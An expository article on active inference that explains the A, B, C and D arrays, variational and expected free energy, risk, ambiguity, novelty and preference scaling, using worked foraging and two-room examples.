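# Active inference agents: expected free energy, prior preferences, and alignment as preference overlap

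## What is an active inference agent?

Active inference is a mathematical framework for describing how an agent perceives, learns and acts. It grew out of theoretical neuroscience, mostly through the work of Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London. Researchers use it to model the behaviour of people and animals and to build artificial agents. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of reading, eye movements, addictive choice and play in the video game Doom. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* (Lyons and Gottfried, 2026) uses the framework to describe how a blind taster identifies a wine.

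An active inference agent uses a probabilistic model of its surroundings to infer from its observations what those surroundings are probably like, and then to pick actions that should bring about the observations it prefers. Its preferences are expressed as a probability distribution, so perceiving and choosing are both operations on probabilities.

### A foraging animal

Suppose an animal feeds in patches of undergrowth. Each patch either holds food or is empty, and the animal cannot see which; it can only sniff. A patch with food usually smells of it, but the wind sometimes carries the scent away, and an empty patch sometimes smells of food because scent drifts in from a neighboring patch. After each sniff, the animal can stay and search or move to the next patch.

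Whether the patch holds food is a *hidden state*, a condition of the world that the animal must infer because it cannot observe it directly. The scent, or its absence, is an *observation*; many papers say *outcome*. Staying and moving on are *actions*. A *policy* is a candidate sequence of actions, such as "stay, stay, move on". (In reinforcement learning the same word usually means a rule for choosing an action in each situation.)

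This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" refers to the hidden states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The *generative process* is the environment that actually produces the scents, here the undergrowth with its wind, rivals and rotting fruit. The animal's *generative model* is its own picture of how food, scent and movement are related. The two can differ a great deal. *Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) simulated ants whose generative process was a T-shaped maze where the food switched arms every 500 steps and the scent trails slowly evaporated. Each ant sensed only the trail pheromone immediately around it, in ten levels of strength, and had no information about where on the map the food lay.

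In *Tutorial 1*, a programming lesson, Heins codes the environment and the agent's model separately. The environment is a function that moves a marker around a grid and returns its position. The model is a set of probability tables, which in this case describe the grid correctly. Models usually fit their environments less well. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, point out that the model normally has far fewer states than the environment. Da Costa and colleagues add that the hidden states in an agent's model may not exist in the outside world at all. Since the agent does all its reasoning inside the model, an error there affects everything it infers and does.

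### The arrays A, B, C and D

In the discrete version of the framework, the model and the preferences fit into four arrays of numbers, which the literature labels with letters.

**D** holds the agent's initial beliefs about the hidden state. If the animal has usually found food in this patch before, D might be 0.75 for "food" and 0.25 for "empty".

**A** holds the probability of each observation given each hidden state. For an unreliable nose it might read:

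| | Patch holds food | Patch is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Scent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No scent | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each column sums to one, because in any state the animal must smell either something or nothing. If its sense of smell were perfect, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

**B** holds the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, so it needs one table per action. Here are both, side by side:

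| Next state | Stay, from food | Stay, from empty | Move on, from food | Move on, from empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Empty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the animal stays, things mostly remain the same, though occasionally a rival arrives or a fruit falls. If it moves on, the next patch has food with probability 0.3, regardless of what the last one held.

**C** holds the prior preferences, a probability distribution that gives higher probability to observations the agent wants more. The animal's C might give 0.9 to "scent" and 0.1 to "no scent". Such an animal wants the scent itself and gets fed only because scent and food tend to occur together. The simulated ants of Friedman and colleagues have this kind of preference, for denser pheromone. A fuller model would add a second observation channel, such as taste, and apply the preference to that instead.

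These arrays grow quickly. For a grid with nine cells and five actions, Heins uses a nine-by-nine A and a B with 405 entries. Larger models therefore split the state into factors. In van Oostrum and colleagues' example maze, one factor is the agent's location (four values) and the other is the reward's side (two values), which makes eight joint states.

Together A, B and D define a probability for every possible history of states and observations under a given sequence of actions:

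P(o₁…o_T, s₁…s_T | actions) = P(s₁) × ∏ P(oₜ | sₜ) × ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

In this formula, s stands for a state, o for an observation and a for an action. The first factor comes from D, the second from A and the third from B. C describes what the agent wants, so it does not appear in the formula, though some authors include preferences in the generative model as a kind of built-in optimism.

### Entropy, KL divergence and model evidence

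Three quantities from information theory and statistics recur in everything that follows. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

H[P] = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability one, and largest when all possibilities are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For two possibilities, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The animal's initial belief of 0.75 and 0.25 has an entropy of 0.56 nats.

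The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

It is zero when Q and P are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping Q and P can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

*Model evidence* is the probability that the model assigns to the observations the agent actually received. For a single observation, the agent adds up over all the states that might have produced it:

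P(o) = Σ P(o | s) P(s)

A model that often gives low probability to what happens is a poor model of its surroundings. The negative logarithm of the probability the model gives an observation, −ln P(o), is called *surprise* or *surprisal*. It measures only how improbable the observation was under the model, not a feeling of astonishment.

### One sniff, worked through

The animal sniffs and smells food. Under its model, the probability that the patch holds food *and* smells is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The probability that the patch is empty and smells anyway is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The evidence for this observation is the sum, 0.65. Bayes' rule divides each part by the total:

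P(food | scent) = 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.923

P(empty | scent) = 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.077

Smith, Friston and Whyte, in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, set a pencil-and-paper exercise with these same numbers. (Their code returns about 0.919, because it adds a small constant before taking logarithms to avoid the logarithm of zero.)

The entropy of the animal's belief has fallen from 0.56 to 0.27 nats. An observation can also make an agent less certain. If the animal had smelled nothing, its probability for food would have been 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43, and the entropy would have risen to 0.68 nats, close to the maximum.

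### Variational free energy

With two states, Bayes' rule takes a few seconds on paper. The trouble is the evidence term, which requires a sum over every state the world might be in. Thirty two-valued features already give more than a billion joint states. Active inference therefore borrows a technique from statistics, variational inference. Instead of computing the exact posterior, the agent starts with some approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it until a computable score is as low as possible. The score is the *variational free energy*:

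F[Q] = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)]

Everything in it is available to the agent. P(o, s) is the joint probability of the observation and a state, which comes straight from A and the prior, as in the 0.60 and 0.05 above. To see why lowering F is a sensible thing to do, write P(o, s) as P(s | o) P(o). The formula then splits in two:

F[Q] = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

The first part is the divergence between the agent's belief Q and the exact posterior. It cannot be negative, so the free energy F is an upper bound on surprise, −ln P(o). The second part does not depend on Q, so a change in belief reduces F only by moving the belief closer to the exact posterior. When the belief equals the exact posterior, F equals −ln P(o).

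Writing the joint probability the other way round, as P(o | s) P(s), gives a second reading:

F[Q] = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − Σ Q(s) ln P(o | s)

Da Costa and colleagues call the first term *complexity*, meaning how far the belief has moved from the prior, and the second *accuracy*, meaning how well the belief accounts for the observation. The animal's sniff shows the trade-off. The surprise of the scent is −ln 0.65 = 0.431 nats, and four candidate beliefs score as follows:

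| Belief that the patch holds food | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over 0.431 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.144 | −0.916 | 1.060 | 0.629 |
| 0.75 (the prior, unchanged) | 0 | −0.570 | 0.570 | 0.139 |
| 0.923 (the exact posterior) | 0.101 | −0.330 | 0.431 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.288 | −0.223 | 0.511 | 0.080 |

Refusing to update reduces accuracy. Jumping to certainty gives the best accuracy of the four but moves further from the prior than one unreliable sniff justifies. The Bayesian posterior minimizes free energy.

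In larger models the agent cannot search over all possible beliefs either, so modellers restrict Q to a simpler family, for instance by treating the state at each moment as independent of the states at other moments. The minimum within that family only approximates the posterior, so the bound stays above the surprise. Da Costa and colleagues describe several such families, each of which trades the quality of the inference against the amount of computation it requires.

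### The loop of perception and action

The agent now goes round a loop, and the foraging animal can go round it once.

*Observe.* The environment produces a scent.

*Infer.* The animal lowers its free energy and arrives at a belief of 0.923 that there is food here.

To score its policies, the agent must predict their outcomes, because variational free energy only evaluates observations already made, which no action can change. If the animal stays, B gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.923 + 0.1 × 0.077 = 0.838 that the patch will hold food at the next step, and A then gives a probability of 0.70 that it will smell. If the animal moves on, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.38. The agent uses such predictions to compute a single number for each policy, the *expected free energy* G, which is lower for policies whose outcomes match the preferences in C and whose observations are informative.

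To act, the agent draws a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power −G. If there are only two policies and one has a G one nat lower than the other's, the agent picks that one 73% of the time. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent carries out only the first action of the chosen policy, then plans again after the next observation. Some versions add a fifth array, E, for habits, which makes certain policies more likely from the start.

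Suppose the animal stays and this time smells nothing. Its prediction of 0.838 serves as the prior, and Bayes' rule lowers its belief in food to 0.565. Smelling nothing also makes it more likely that the first whiff was a stray one, so the animal's belief that there was food at the first sniff drops from 0.923 to 0.808.

*Learning* changes the arrays themselves, more slowly than inference changes the agent's beliefs about the patch in front of it. The agent usually stores each column of A as counts, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability tables. Suppose the animal starts with counts of 8 and 2 in the "food" column, as if it remembered ten sniffs at full patches, eight of them with a scent. After the two sniffs above, it adds 0.808 to the first count, its belief that food was present when it smelled something, and 0.565 to the second,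 its belief that food was present when it smelled nothing. The probability of a scent given food falls from 0.80 to 0.77. With starting counts of 80 and 20, it would have barely changed. *pymdp* (2022), the paper on a Python library for such agents, uses "learning" in this sense for A, B and D.

The agent never learns for certain which state it was in, so it divides each observation among the columns according to its beliefs about the state. If those beliefs are mistaken, it will assign evidence to the wrong columns. Van Oostrum and colleagues note that the exact posterior over the arrays is not a Dirichlet distribution, so the rule is an approximation.

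### Where the framework came from

Friston began publishing on free energy and the brain in the mid-2000s. *A free energy principle for the brain* (Friston, Kilner and Harrison, 2006) argued that a system can lower its free energy either by changing the beliefs it encodes, which is perception, or by changing how it samples the environment, which is action. *The free-energy principle* (Friston, 2010), a review, presented the idea as a unified theory of the brain. The early models worked in continuous time, and the discrete arrays came later.

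In 2015 Friston, Rigoli and colleagues moved from explaining observations to planning for them. Their paper, *Active inference and epistemic value*, started from the premise that agents minimise the expected free energy of future outcomes, and showed that this quantity covers both getting what one prefers and finding things out. In 2017 Friston and colleagues published a *process theory*, a proposal about how neurons might carry out the computations. In the version that Da Costa and colleagues later derived, the average firing rates of groups of neurons represent beliefs about states and change in whichever direction lowers free energy fastest.

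Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston published a textbook, *Active Inference*, in 2022. The pymdp paper appeared the same year, as did a long practical guide by Smith, Friston and Whyte, *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data*. Before then, newcomers had a hard time learning the subject. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment and complex systems, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that many of the original papers present the material horribly. He compared the state of the formalism to physics in the 1920s, when people were still working out which versions of quantum mechanics were equivalent.

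### The free energy principle and active inference

The *free energy principle* is a claim about physical systems in general, though people often use the name interchangeably with active inference. It applies to anything that persists for some time and has a statistical boundary, meaning that its inside and outside influence each other only through that boundary. According to the principle, one can always describe the inside of such a thing as if it were inferring the state of the outside by minimising free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) frames the underlying question as "if things exist, what must they do?" It compares the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics, which experiments can't refute and which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. On this account, a theory becomes testable only when someone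 commits to a specific generative model of a specific system.

Active inference can be used as a recipe. Someone writes down A, B, C and D, chooses a method of inference and a rule for scoring policies, and runs the loop. Van Oostrum and colleagues set out the whole procedure, with working code, but leave it to other papers to explain why an agent should minimise expected free energy. Lyons and Gottfried use the recipe to describe wine tasters and state that they do not claim a taster's brain literally computes free energy. The term is somewhat ambiguous, since Da Costa and colleagues apply it both to a principle that follows from persistence and to a hypothesis about neurons.

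Kulveit ranked the claims by how widely neuroscientists accept them. He thought it was now fairly uncontroversial that brains predict their sensory input, but more disputed that the same equations also govern action. He was unsure whether the ambition to explain all living things this way goes too far. Someone can build an agent without settling any of this. An agent with good arrays may find its food even if the principle turns out to be empty, and its success would be weak evidence for the principle, because the builder chose the arrays.

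## What does expected free energy measure?

An active inference agent favours policies with low expected free energy, G. A policy's G is lower when it is expected to lead to preferred outcomes or informative observations. Both contributions are measured in nats, so the agent can add them.

The formula closely resembles variational free energy. For an observation already made, the agent averages ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) over its beliefs about the state. A future step has no observation yet, so the agent also averages over the observations it predicts:

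G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)]

Here π is the policy, and Q(s | π) is the agent's prediction of the state at a future step, made by applying B to its current belief. E is the average over all pairs of state and observation, weighted by their predicted probability P(o | s) Q(s | π). Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, define G with this weighting and describe it as the variational free energy expected under beliefs about future outcomes.

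In variational free energy, P(o, s) is the agent's model of how states and observations actually go together, but in G it has to encode the agent's preferences, since nothing else in the formula could. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) argues that using one symbol for both roles has introduced hidden inconsistencies into the literature. It uses separate distributions for the forecast of what will happen under the policy and the target that encodes what the agent wants.

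The target can express preferences over observations or over hidden states. For observations, the usual choice is

P(o, s) = C(o) Q(s | o, π)

where C(o) is the preferred probability of observation o, and Q(s | o, π) is what the agent would believe about the state after seeing o. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, notes that this is a convention, which the framework itself does not force on anyone.

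### Two ways to split G

Putting that target into the definition gives

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln Q(s | o, π) − ln C(o)]

The difference between the first two terms compares the agent's belief before the observation with its belief after it. Averaged over everything the agent might see, that difference is minus a KL divergence, so

G(π) = −E[KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]] − E[ln C(o)]

The averaged divergence is the *epistemic value*, the information about hidden states that the agent expects to gain. E[ln C(o)] is the *pragmatic value*, the expected log-probability of the outcomes under the preferences. It averages logarithms of probabilities, so it is never above zero. G is the negative of their sum.

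The other split needs one application of Bayes' rule. The agent can write the predicted probability of a state and an observation together in two ways:

P(o | s) Q(s | π) = Q(o | π) Q(s | o, π)

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

ln Q(s | π) − ln Q(s | o, π) = ln Q(o | π) − ln P(o | s)

Substituting the right-hand side into G and collecting terms,

G(π) = E[ln Q(o | π) − ln C(o)] + E[−ln P(o | s)]

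G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

The KL divergence is the *risk*, which measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The remaining sum is the *ambiguity*, the average entropy of the columns of A, weighted by how likely the policy makes each state. The entropy of a column is how uncertain the observation would be if the agent knew the state.

The two splits give the same number for every policy and any preferences, as long as Q(s | o, π) is the exact posterior implied by the agent's own predictions. If the agent only approximates that posterior, the two splits can give different numbers.

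Expanding everything into entropies makes the relationship plainer:

G(π) = −H[Q(o | π)] + ambiguity − pragmatic value

The first two terms together equal the negative of the epistemic value, and the first and last together equal the risk. The entropy of the predicted observations therefore contributes to both information seeking and preference seeking. Parr (2020), in *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, concludes that exploring and exploiting overlap and are not simply two motives added together. So it would be a mistake to read risk as "what the agent wants" and ambiguity as "its curiosity", because the risk includes one of the two terms that make up the epistemic value.

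Pragmatic value is also called extrinsic value or utility, and epistemic value is called information gain, intrinsic value or salience. Parr's paper reverses the sign, so its agents maximise G.

### Two rooms

Suppose a hungry agent has to choose between two rooms. The clear room holds food with probability 0.6, and the agent sees food there exactly when it is present. The murky room holds food with probability 0.8, but the agent's observation there is correct only 75% of the time, whether or not there is food. C assigns probability 0.9 to seeing food and 0.1 to seeing nothing. The agent chooses one room and looks once.

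In the clear room the predicted probability of seeing food is also 0.6. The risk is

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311

with the last digit rounded from the exact sum. There is no ambiguity, because each state produces one observation for certain. G is 0.311.

In the murky room the agent may see food that is there or food that is not, so the probability of seeing food is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The risk is

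0.65 ln(0.65 / 0.9) + 0.35 ln(0.35 / 0.1) = −0.212 + 0.438 = 0.227

Both columns of A contain 0.75 and 0.25, in opposite orders, so both have the same entropy:

−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562

That is the ambiguity, and G is 0.789.

The second split provides a check. In the clear room, one look removes all uncertainty, so the expected information gain equals the entropy of the agent's initial belief. For a belief of 0.6 and 0.4, that is 0.673 nats. In the murky room, seeing food would raise the agent's belief in food from 0.80 to 0.923, and seeing nothing would lower it to 0.571. The information gains are 0.059 and 0.134 nats, and their average, weighted by the probabilities of the two observations (0.65 and 0.35), is 0.085 nats. The pragmatic values for the clear and murky rooms are 0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1 = −0.984 and 0.65 ln 0.9 + 0.35 ln 0.1 = −0.874, respectively.

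| | Clear room | Murky room |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that food is there | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Probability of seeing food | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Risk | 0.311 | 0.227 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.562 |
| **G, as risk plus ambiguity** | **0.311** | **0.789** |
| Epistemic value | 0.673 | 0.085 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.984 | −0.874 |
| **G, as minus both values** | **0.311** | **0.789** |

### From scores to choices

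The rule by which the agent draws a policy, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power −G, is called a *softmax*. Its general form has one extra parameter, γ:

P(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

The sum runs over all available policies. With γ = 1, the clear room has a weight of exp(−0.311) = 0.733 and the murky room has a weight of exp(−0.789) = 0.454. The agent therefore picks the clear room with probability 0.733 / 1.187, or about 0.62.

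The precision γ sets how strictly the agent follows its scores. At γ = 0, it ignores them and picks each option with equal probability. At γ = 4, it would pick the clear room 87% of the time, and at γ = 10, 99% of the time. Da Costa and colleagues interpret γ as the agent's confidence in its choice of policy and link it to the firing of dopamine neurons.

Only differences between policies' scores affect the choice. Adding the same amount to every policy's G multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Even a large ambiguity term therefore has no effect on the choice if it is the same for every policy.

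### What the agent gives up to see clearly

The murky room is more likely to contain food, the agent is more likely to see food there, and the risk is lower. If the agent scored the rooms by risk alone, it would choose the murky room with a probability of 52%. Adding the murky room's ambiguity of 0.562 nats reverses this preference.

With everything else as above, the effect is large enough that the agent favours the clear room until that room's chance of food falls to about 0.39, less than half the chance in the murky room. If the clear room's chance of food stays at its original value, the agent becomes indifferent only when the murky room's cues are right about 94% of the time.

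No later decision depends on what the agent sees, so the information is useless to it in the ordinary sense. G still counts it, with one nat of expected information offsetting one nat of expected log-preference. The clear room offers 0.588 nats more information than the murky room, but its chance of seeing food is only five percentage points lower. For stronger preferences to offset the extra information, C would have to favour seeing food over seeing nothing by about 128,000 to 1, when even nine to one seems like a strong preference.

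The example also shows that epistemic value depends on what the agent doesn't yet know, as well as on how good its senses are. If the agent were already certain that the clear room contained food, looking there would teach it nothing, even in good light, and the epistemic value would be zero.

### Adding up several steps

A policy usually covers more than one step. *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (2020) gives the common form, which scores each future step separately and adds the scores. Van Oostrum and colleagues obtain the same sum by treating both the predicted states and the preferences as independent across steps.

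This simplification can count the same information twice, as their maze example shows. The agent plans two moves among the centre, the two arms and a spot with a cue that reveals which arm holds the reward. Summing their table of policy probabilities by first move gives 0.30 for the cue, 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for the centre, so the agent slightly favours checking the cue first. But the most probable single plan, at 0.091, is to go to the cue and stay there. The prediction for the second step ignores what the agent will have learned at the first, so adding the two steps' scores counts the cue's information twice. A plan to visit the cue and then return to the centre gets only 0.046, though it would actually yield as much information and no less reward.

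### Preferences over states

The hungry agent in the two rooms has preferences about what it sees. A modeller could instead make it want food to be there. The target is then P(o, s) = P(o | s) C(s), and the definition of G gives

G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

The ambiguity is the same as before. The risk now compares predicted and preferred *states*.

To compare the two kinds of risk, the preferences have to match. They match if the preferred observations are the ones that the preferred states would produce through A:

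C(o) = Σ P(o | s) C(s)

In that case the risk over states is at least as large as the risk over outcomes. To see why, take the joint distribution of states and observations that the agent predicts, and the one it prefers. The KL divergence between them can be worked out state first or observation first. Going state first, it equals the risk over states, because both distributions use the same A and there is nothing more to add. Going observation first, it equals the risk over outcomes plus the average divergence between the predicted and preferred beliefs about the state, given each observation. Hence

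risk over states = risk over outcomes + E[KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ C(s | o)]]

The last term cannot be negative. Two different distributions over states look more alike when seen through the same unreliable senses.

Suppose the agent wants food to be there with probability 0.9 in whichever room it enters. In the clear room, the two kinds of risk are equal because the agent sees food exactly when food is there. In the murky room, the risk over states is KL[(0.8, 0.2) ‖ (0.9, 0.1)], or 0.0444 nats. The matching preference over observations is to see food with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, which gives a risk over outcomes of 0.0058 nats. The gap between the two risks is 0.0386 nats, or 87% of the risk over states. Da Costa and colleagues treat this gap as approximately zero when they replace one kind of risk with the other, and report that a widely used program in the SPM software calculates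 risk over outcomes.

The inequality depends on the matching. If the modeller sets the preference to "0.9 for food" over observations in one version and over states in another, the murky room's risk is 0.227 in the first and 0.044 in the second, which reverses the inequality. With the preference over states, G for the murky room is 0.607, and the agent picks the clear room 57% of the time instead of 62%.

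Even with matching preferences, the two versions can rank policies differently. If the clear room's chance of food is lowered to 0.47, its G is 0.579. The murky room's G is 0.607 with risk over states, so the agent chooses the clear room, but 0.568 with risk over outcomes, so the agent chooses the murky room. An agent choosing between given policies can therefore minimise the version over states without minimising the version over outcomes. Champion and colleagues remark that minimising the first also minimises the second, because the first is an upper bound on the second, but that does not hold for this kind of choice.

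Their main result is that the two versions are consistent only if the preferred distribution over observations is a weighted average of the columns of A, which restricts what an agent can prefer. In their example, cues are right 60% of the time and the preference for one observation is 0.8. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. The murky room has the same problem. Even when food is certain to be there, the agent sees it only 75% of the time, so the room's A, taken on its own, can only match preferences for seeing food between 0.25 and 0.75. A preference of 0.9 would require state preferences of 1.3 and −0.3.

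Counting the room as part of the state removes the contradiction, because the clear room's columns extend the range to 0–1. But then at least 0.6 of the preferred probability has to go to "in the clear room, with food", so a preference about seeing food becomes partly a preference about where to be.

A modeller can still use a C of 0.9 with risk over outcomes, as in the worked example, and the two splits derived above remain exactly equal. But this choice loses the link to risk over states, which on Champion and colleagues' account is the one version for which they found a published justification. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) has since offered another justification, which adds extra priors to a variational free energy. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) uses risk over states and therefore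 describes G as a conservative bound on expected utility plus expected information gain.

### Novelty

So far the agent has known its A. An agent that is still learning the table can also gain information about the table itself, and G then has another term, the *novelty*:

novelty = E[KL[Q(A | o, s) ‖ Q(A)]]

This term is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about A from one more pairing of state and observation. It lowers G, so the agent prefers situations whose workings it has not yet learned. *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes* (2022), a study of how people detect changes, writes it as a third quantity in the epistemic–pragmatic split, next to extrinsic and epistemic value.

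Da Costa and colleagues give an approximation for an agent that stores A as Dirichlet counts. If a column has counts a₁, a₂ and so on, with total a₀, then one more observation of type j in that state is worth about ½(1/aⱼ − 1/a₀) nats. Averaged over the observations the agent expects, this simplifies to

novelty ≈ (n − 1) / (2a₀)

where n is the number of possible observations. Only the total count matters. A foraging animal with counts of 8 and 2 for scent and no scent in a patch with food would expect about 0.05 nats from another sniff in such a patch. With counts of 80 and 20 it would expect 0.005. As *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) puts it in terms of the same formula, extensive exposure makes the counts large and the novelty small.

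Suppose the hungry agent knows the clear room thoroughly, but each column of its table for the murky room has a total count of only four, 3 right and 1 wrong. The approximation gives a novelty of 0.125 nats, while the exact value is 0.104. Subtracting the exact value lowers the murky room's G from 0.789 to 0.685, which reduces the clear room's probability from 0.62 to 0.59.

The ambiguity of 0.562 nats came from the average table, so part of it reflects the agent's ignorance about how reliable the cues are. That part is exactly the novelty, and subtracting it leaves 0.458 nats, the noise that the agent expects to remain even when it knows the table. An agent scored this way still avoids the murky room because the light is bad, but no longer because it has visited too rarely to know how bad the light is.

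Some papers get the same result by treating A as another hidden state. The epistemic value then already includes novelty, so subtracting novelty again would count it twice.

### When ambiguity has no effect

If each state always produces the same observation, ambiguity is zero for every policy. If observations are equally noisy in every state, ambiguity is positive but the same for every policy, so it cancels in the softmax. In both cases the agent just minimises risk. Engineers call this *KL control*, which picks actions that bring a predicted distribution close to a desired one. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes active inference as KL control with an ambiguity term added.

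If both rooms have the same poor light, with cues that are right 75% of the time, the formerly clear room has a predicted 0.55 probability of seeing food, a risk of 0.406 and a G of 0.968. The murky room's G is still 0.789. The agent now favors the murky room, which has more food, and picks it 54% of the time. It still expects to learn more in the other room, 0.126 nats against 0.085, but not by enough to reverse this. The difference in expected learning comes entirely from the entropy of the predicted observations, which is part of the risk.

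*Linear Gaussian* models describe continuous quantities, such as position and speed, that change by linear rules and carry bell-shaped noise of fixed size. Much of classical navigation and tracking uses them. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved that in these systems the terms responsible for exploring become constant, which leaves KL control. An action added to such a system moves the centre of the predicted bell curve without changing its width, and the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so every policy is expected to yield the same amount of information.

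Corva shows that changing only the agent's model of its sensor can bring the difference back. An agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its prediction has a variance of 2 at either position before it looks. If the sensor's noise variance is the same everywhere, the two actions are equally informative. If the noise variance is instead 1 + x² at position x, it is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2. The expected information is then ½ ln(3/1) = 0.55 nats for staying and ½ ln(7/5) = 0.17 nats for moving. The formula for G is the same under both sensor models.

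Corva also built two agents for a maze with a cue, identical except that one models the cue as sharper at close range. Both headed for the same arm, which happened to contain the cue. The agent with the better sensor model read the cue, learned that the reward was on the other side and crossed over. The other had the same observations available there, but stayed. In a second test, Corva moved the cue off the path. For the first agent, expected information favoured going to the cue by 1.72 nats, but preference favoured the other direction by 4.49 nats, so its first step was not towards the cue. A one-step agent counts the information it will gain next, but not how that information would help it later.

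The opposite failure, in which preferences no longer affect G, is also possible. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, examined agents that treat all their uncertain quantities as independent, a common shortcut for reducing computation. Under that approximation, G only steers the agent towards unambiguous states. Such an agent would pick the clear room 64% of the time, even if that room never had any food.

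## How does the C matrix tell an agent what to want?

The hungry agent's C held only two numbers, 0.9 for seeing food and 0.1 for seeing nothing. In most programs C is a larger table, with one row for each possible observation and one column for each time step. An agent with several senses has one table for each sense. Modellers usually enter the values on a logarithmic scale, and the program converts each column into a probability distribution.

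### From log-preferences to probabilities

Here is a C for an animal that plans three steps ahead and can taste food, nothing or something bitter:

| Taste | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bitter | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The entries are *log-preferences*, in nats. The program applies a softmax to each column:

C(o) = exp(c(o)) / Σ exp(c(o′))

The third column becomes 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and each of the first two becomes 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. This animal avoids bitter fruit at every step but doesn't mind going without food until the third.

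As with the scores of policies, only the differences within a column matter. A gap of 1 nat makes one outcome about 2.7 times as probable as another, a gap of 3 nats about 20 times (e³), and a gap of 6 nats about 400 times. So if all the other entries in a column are negative, an entry of zero marks the outcome the agent wants most, not one it is indifferent to.

The size of the normalising sum has no effect on the agent's choice either. The pragmatic value of a policy at one step is

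E[ln C(o)] = Σ Q(o | π) c(o) − ln Σ exp(c(o′))

and the second term is the same for every policy. What counts is the average log-preference of the outcomes that a policy is expected to produce.

If C's entries are finite, the softmax never gives an outcome zero probability, so C can discourage an outcome but not forbid it. If an outcome's log preference is 12 nats below the alternative's, a 1% chance of it raises a policy's expected free energy by only 0.12 nats, which an extra 0.12 nats of expected information would offset.

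Each column applies to a set time step, which is awkward when a preference should depend on events. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) gives the example of a simulated computer user who points at targets on a screen and should prefer a new target once the last one has been selected. A fixed schedule of columns works here only if the modeller knows in advance how long each selection takes. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) describes a more general arrangement, where the agent has preferences over whole histories of states and observations. Before each decision, the agent infers its preferences for the future, given what has happened so far.

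Separate tables for separate senses have a similar limitation. The risks of the different senses are added, so a preference in one table cannot depend on an observation from another sense. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022) encountered this problem in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference*, where an agent has to move squares to the bottom-left corner of an image and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. With one table for shape and another for horizontal position, the modeller could express "prefer left" or "prefer right", but not "prefer left if it is a square". Their program therefore lets the modeller group several kinds of observation and write one joint table for the group.

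### Scaling C

Multiplying every log-preference by the same positive number keeps their order but changes how much they count relative to information. Suppose an animal can either climb to a lookout, where it will find no food but will see for certain which of two equally likely valleys holds fruit, or search a familiar bush, where it has a 30% chance of finding food and will learn nothing new. It has the same log-preference for every view. The lookout is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information, and the bush is worth 0.3 times the difference between the animal's log-preferences for food and no food.

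| Gap between food and nothing (nats) | Food preferred to nothing by | Probability of choosing the lookout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 45% |
| 6 | 400 to 1 | 25% |
| 12 | 163,000 to 1 | 5% |

The break-even point is a gap of 2.3 nats, or ten to one.

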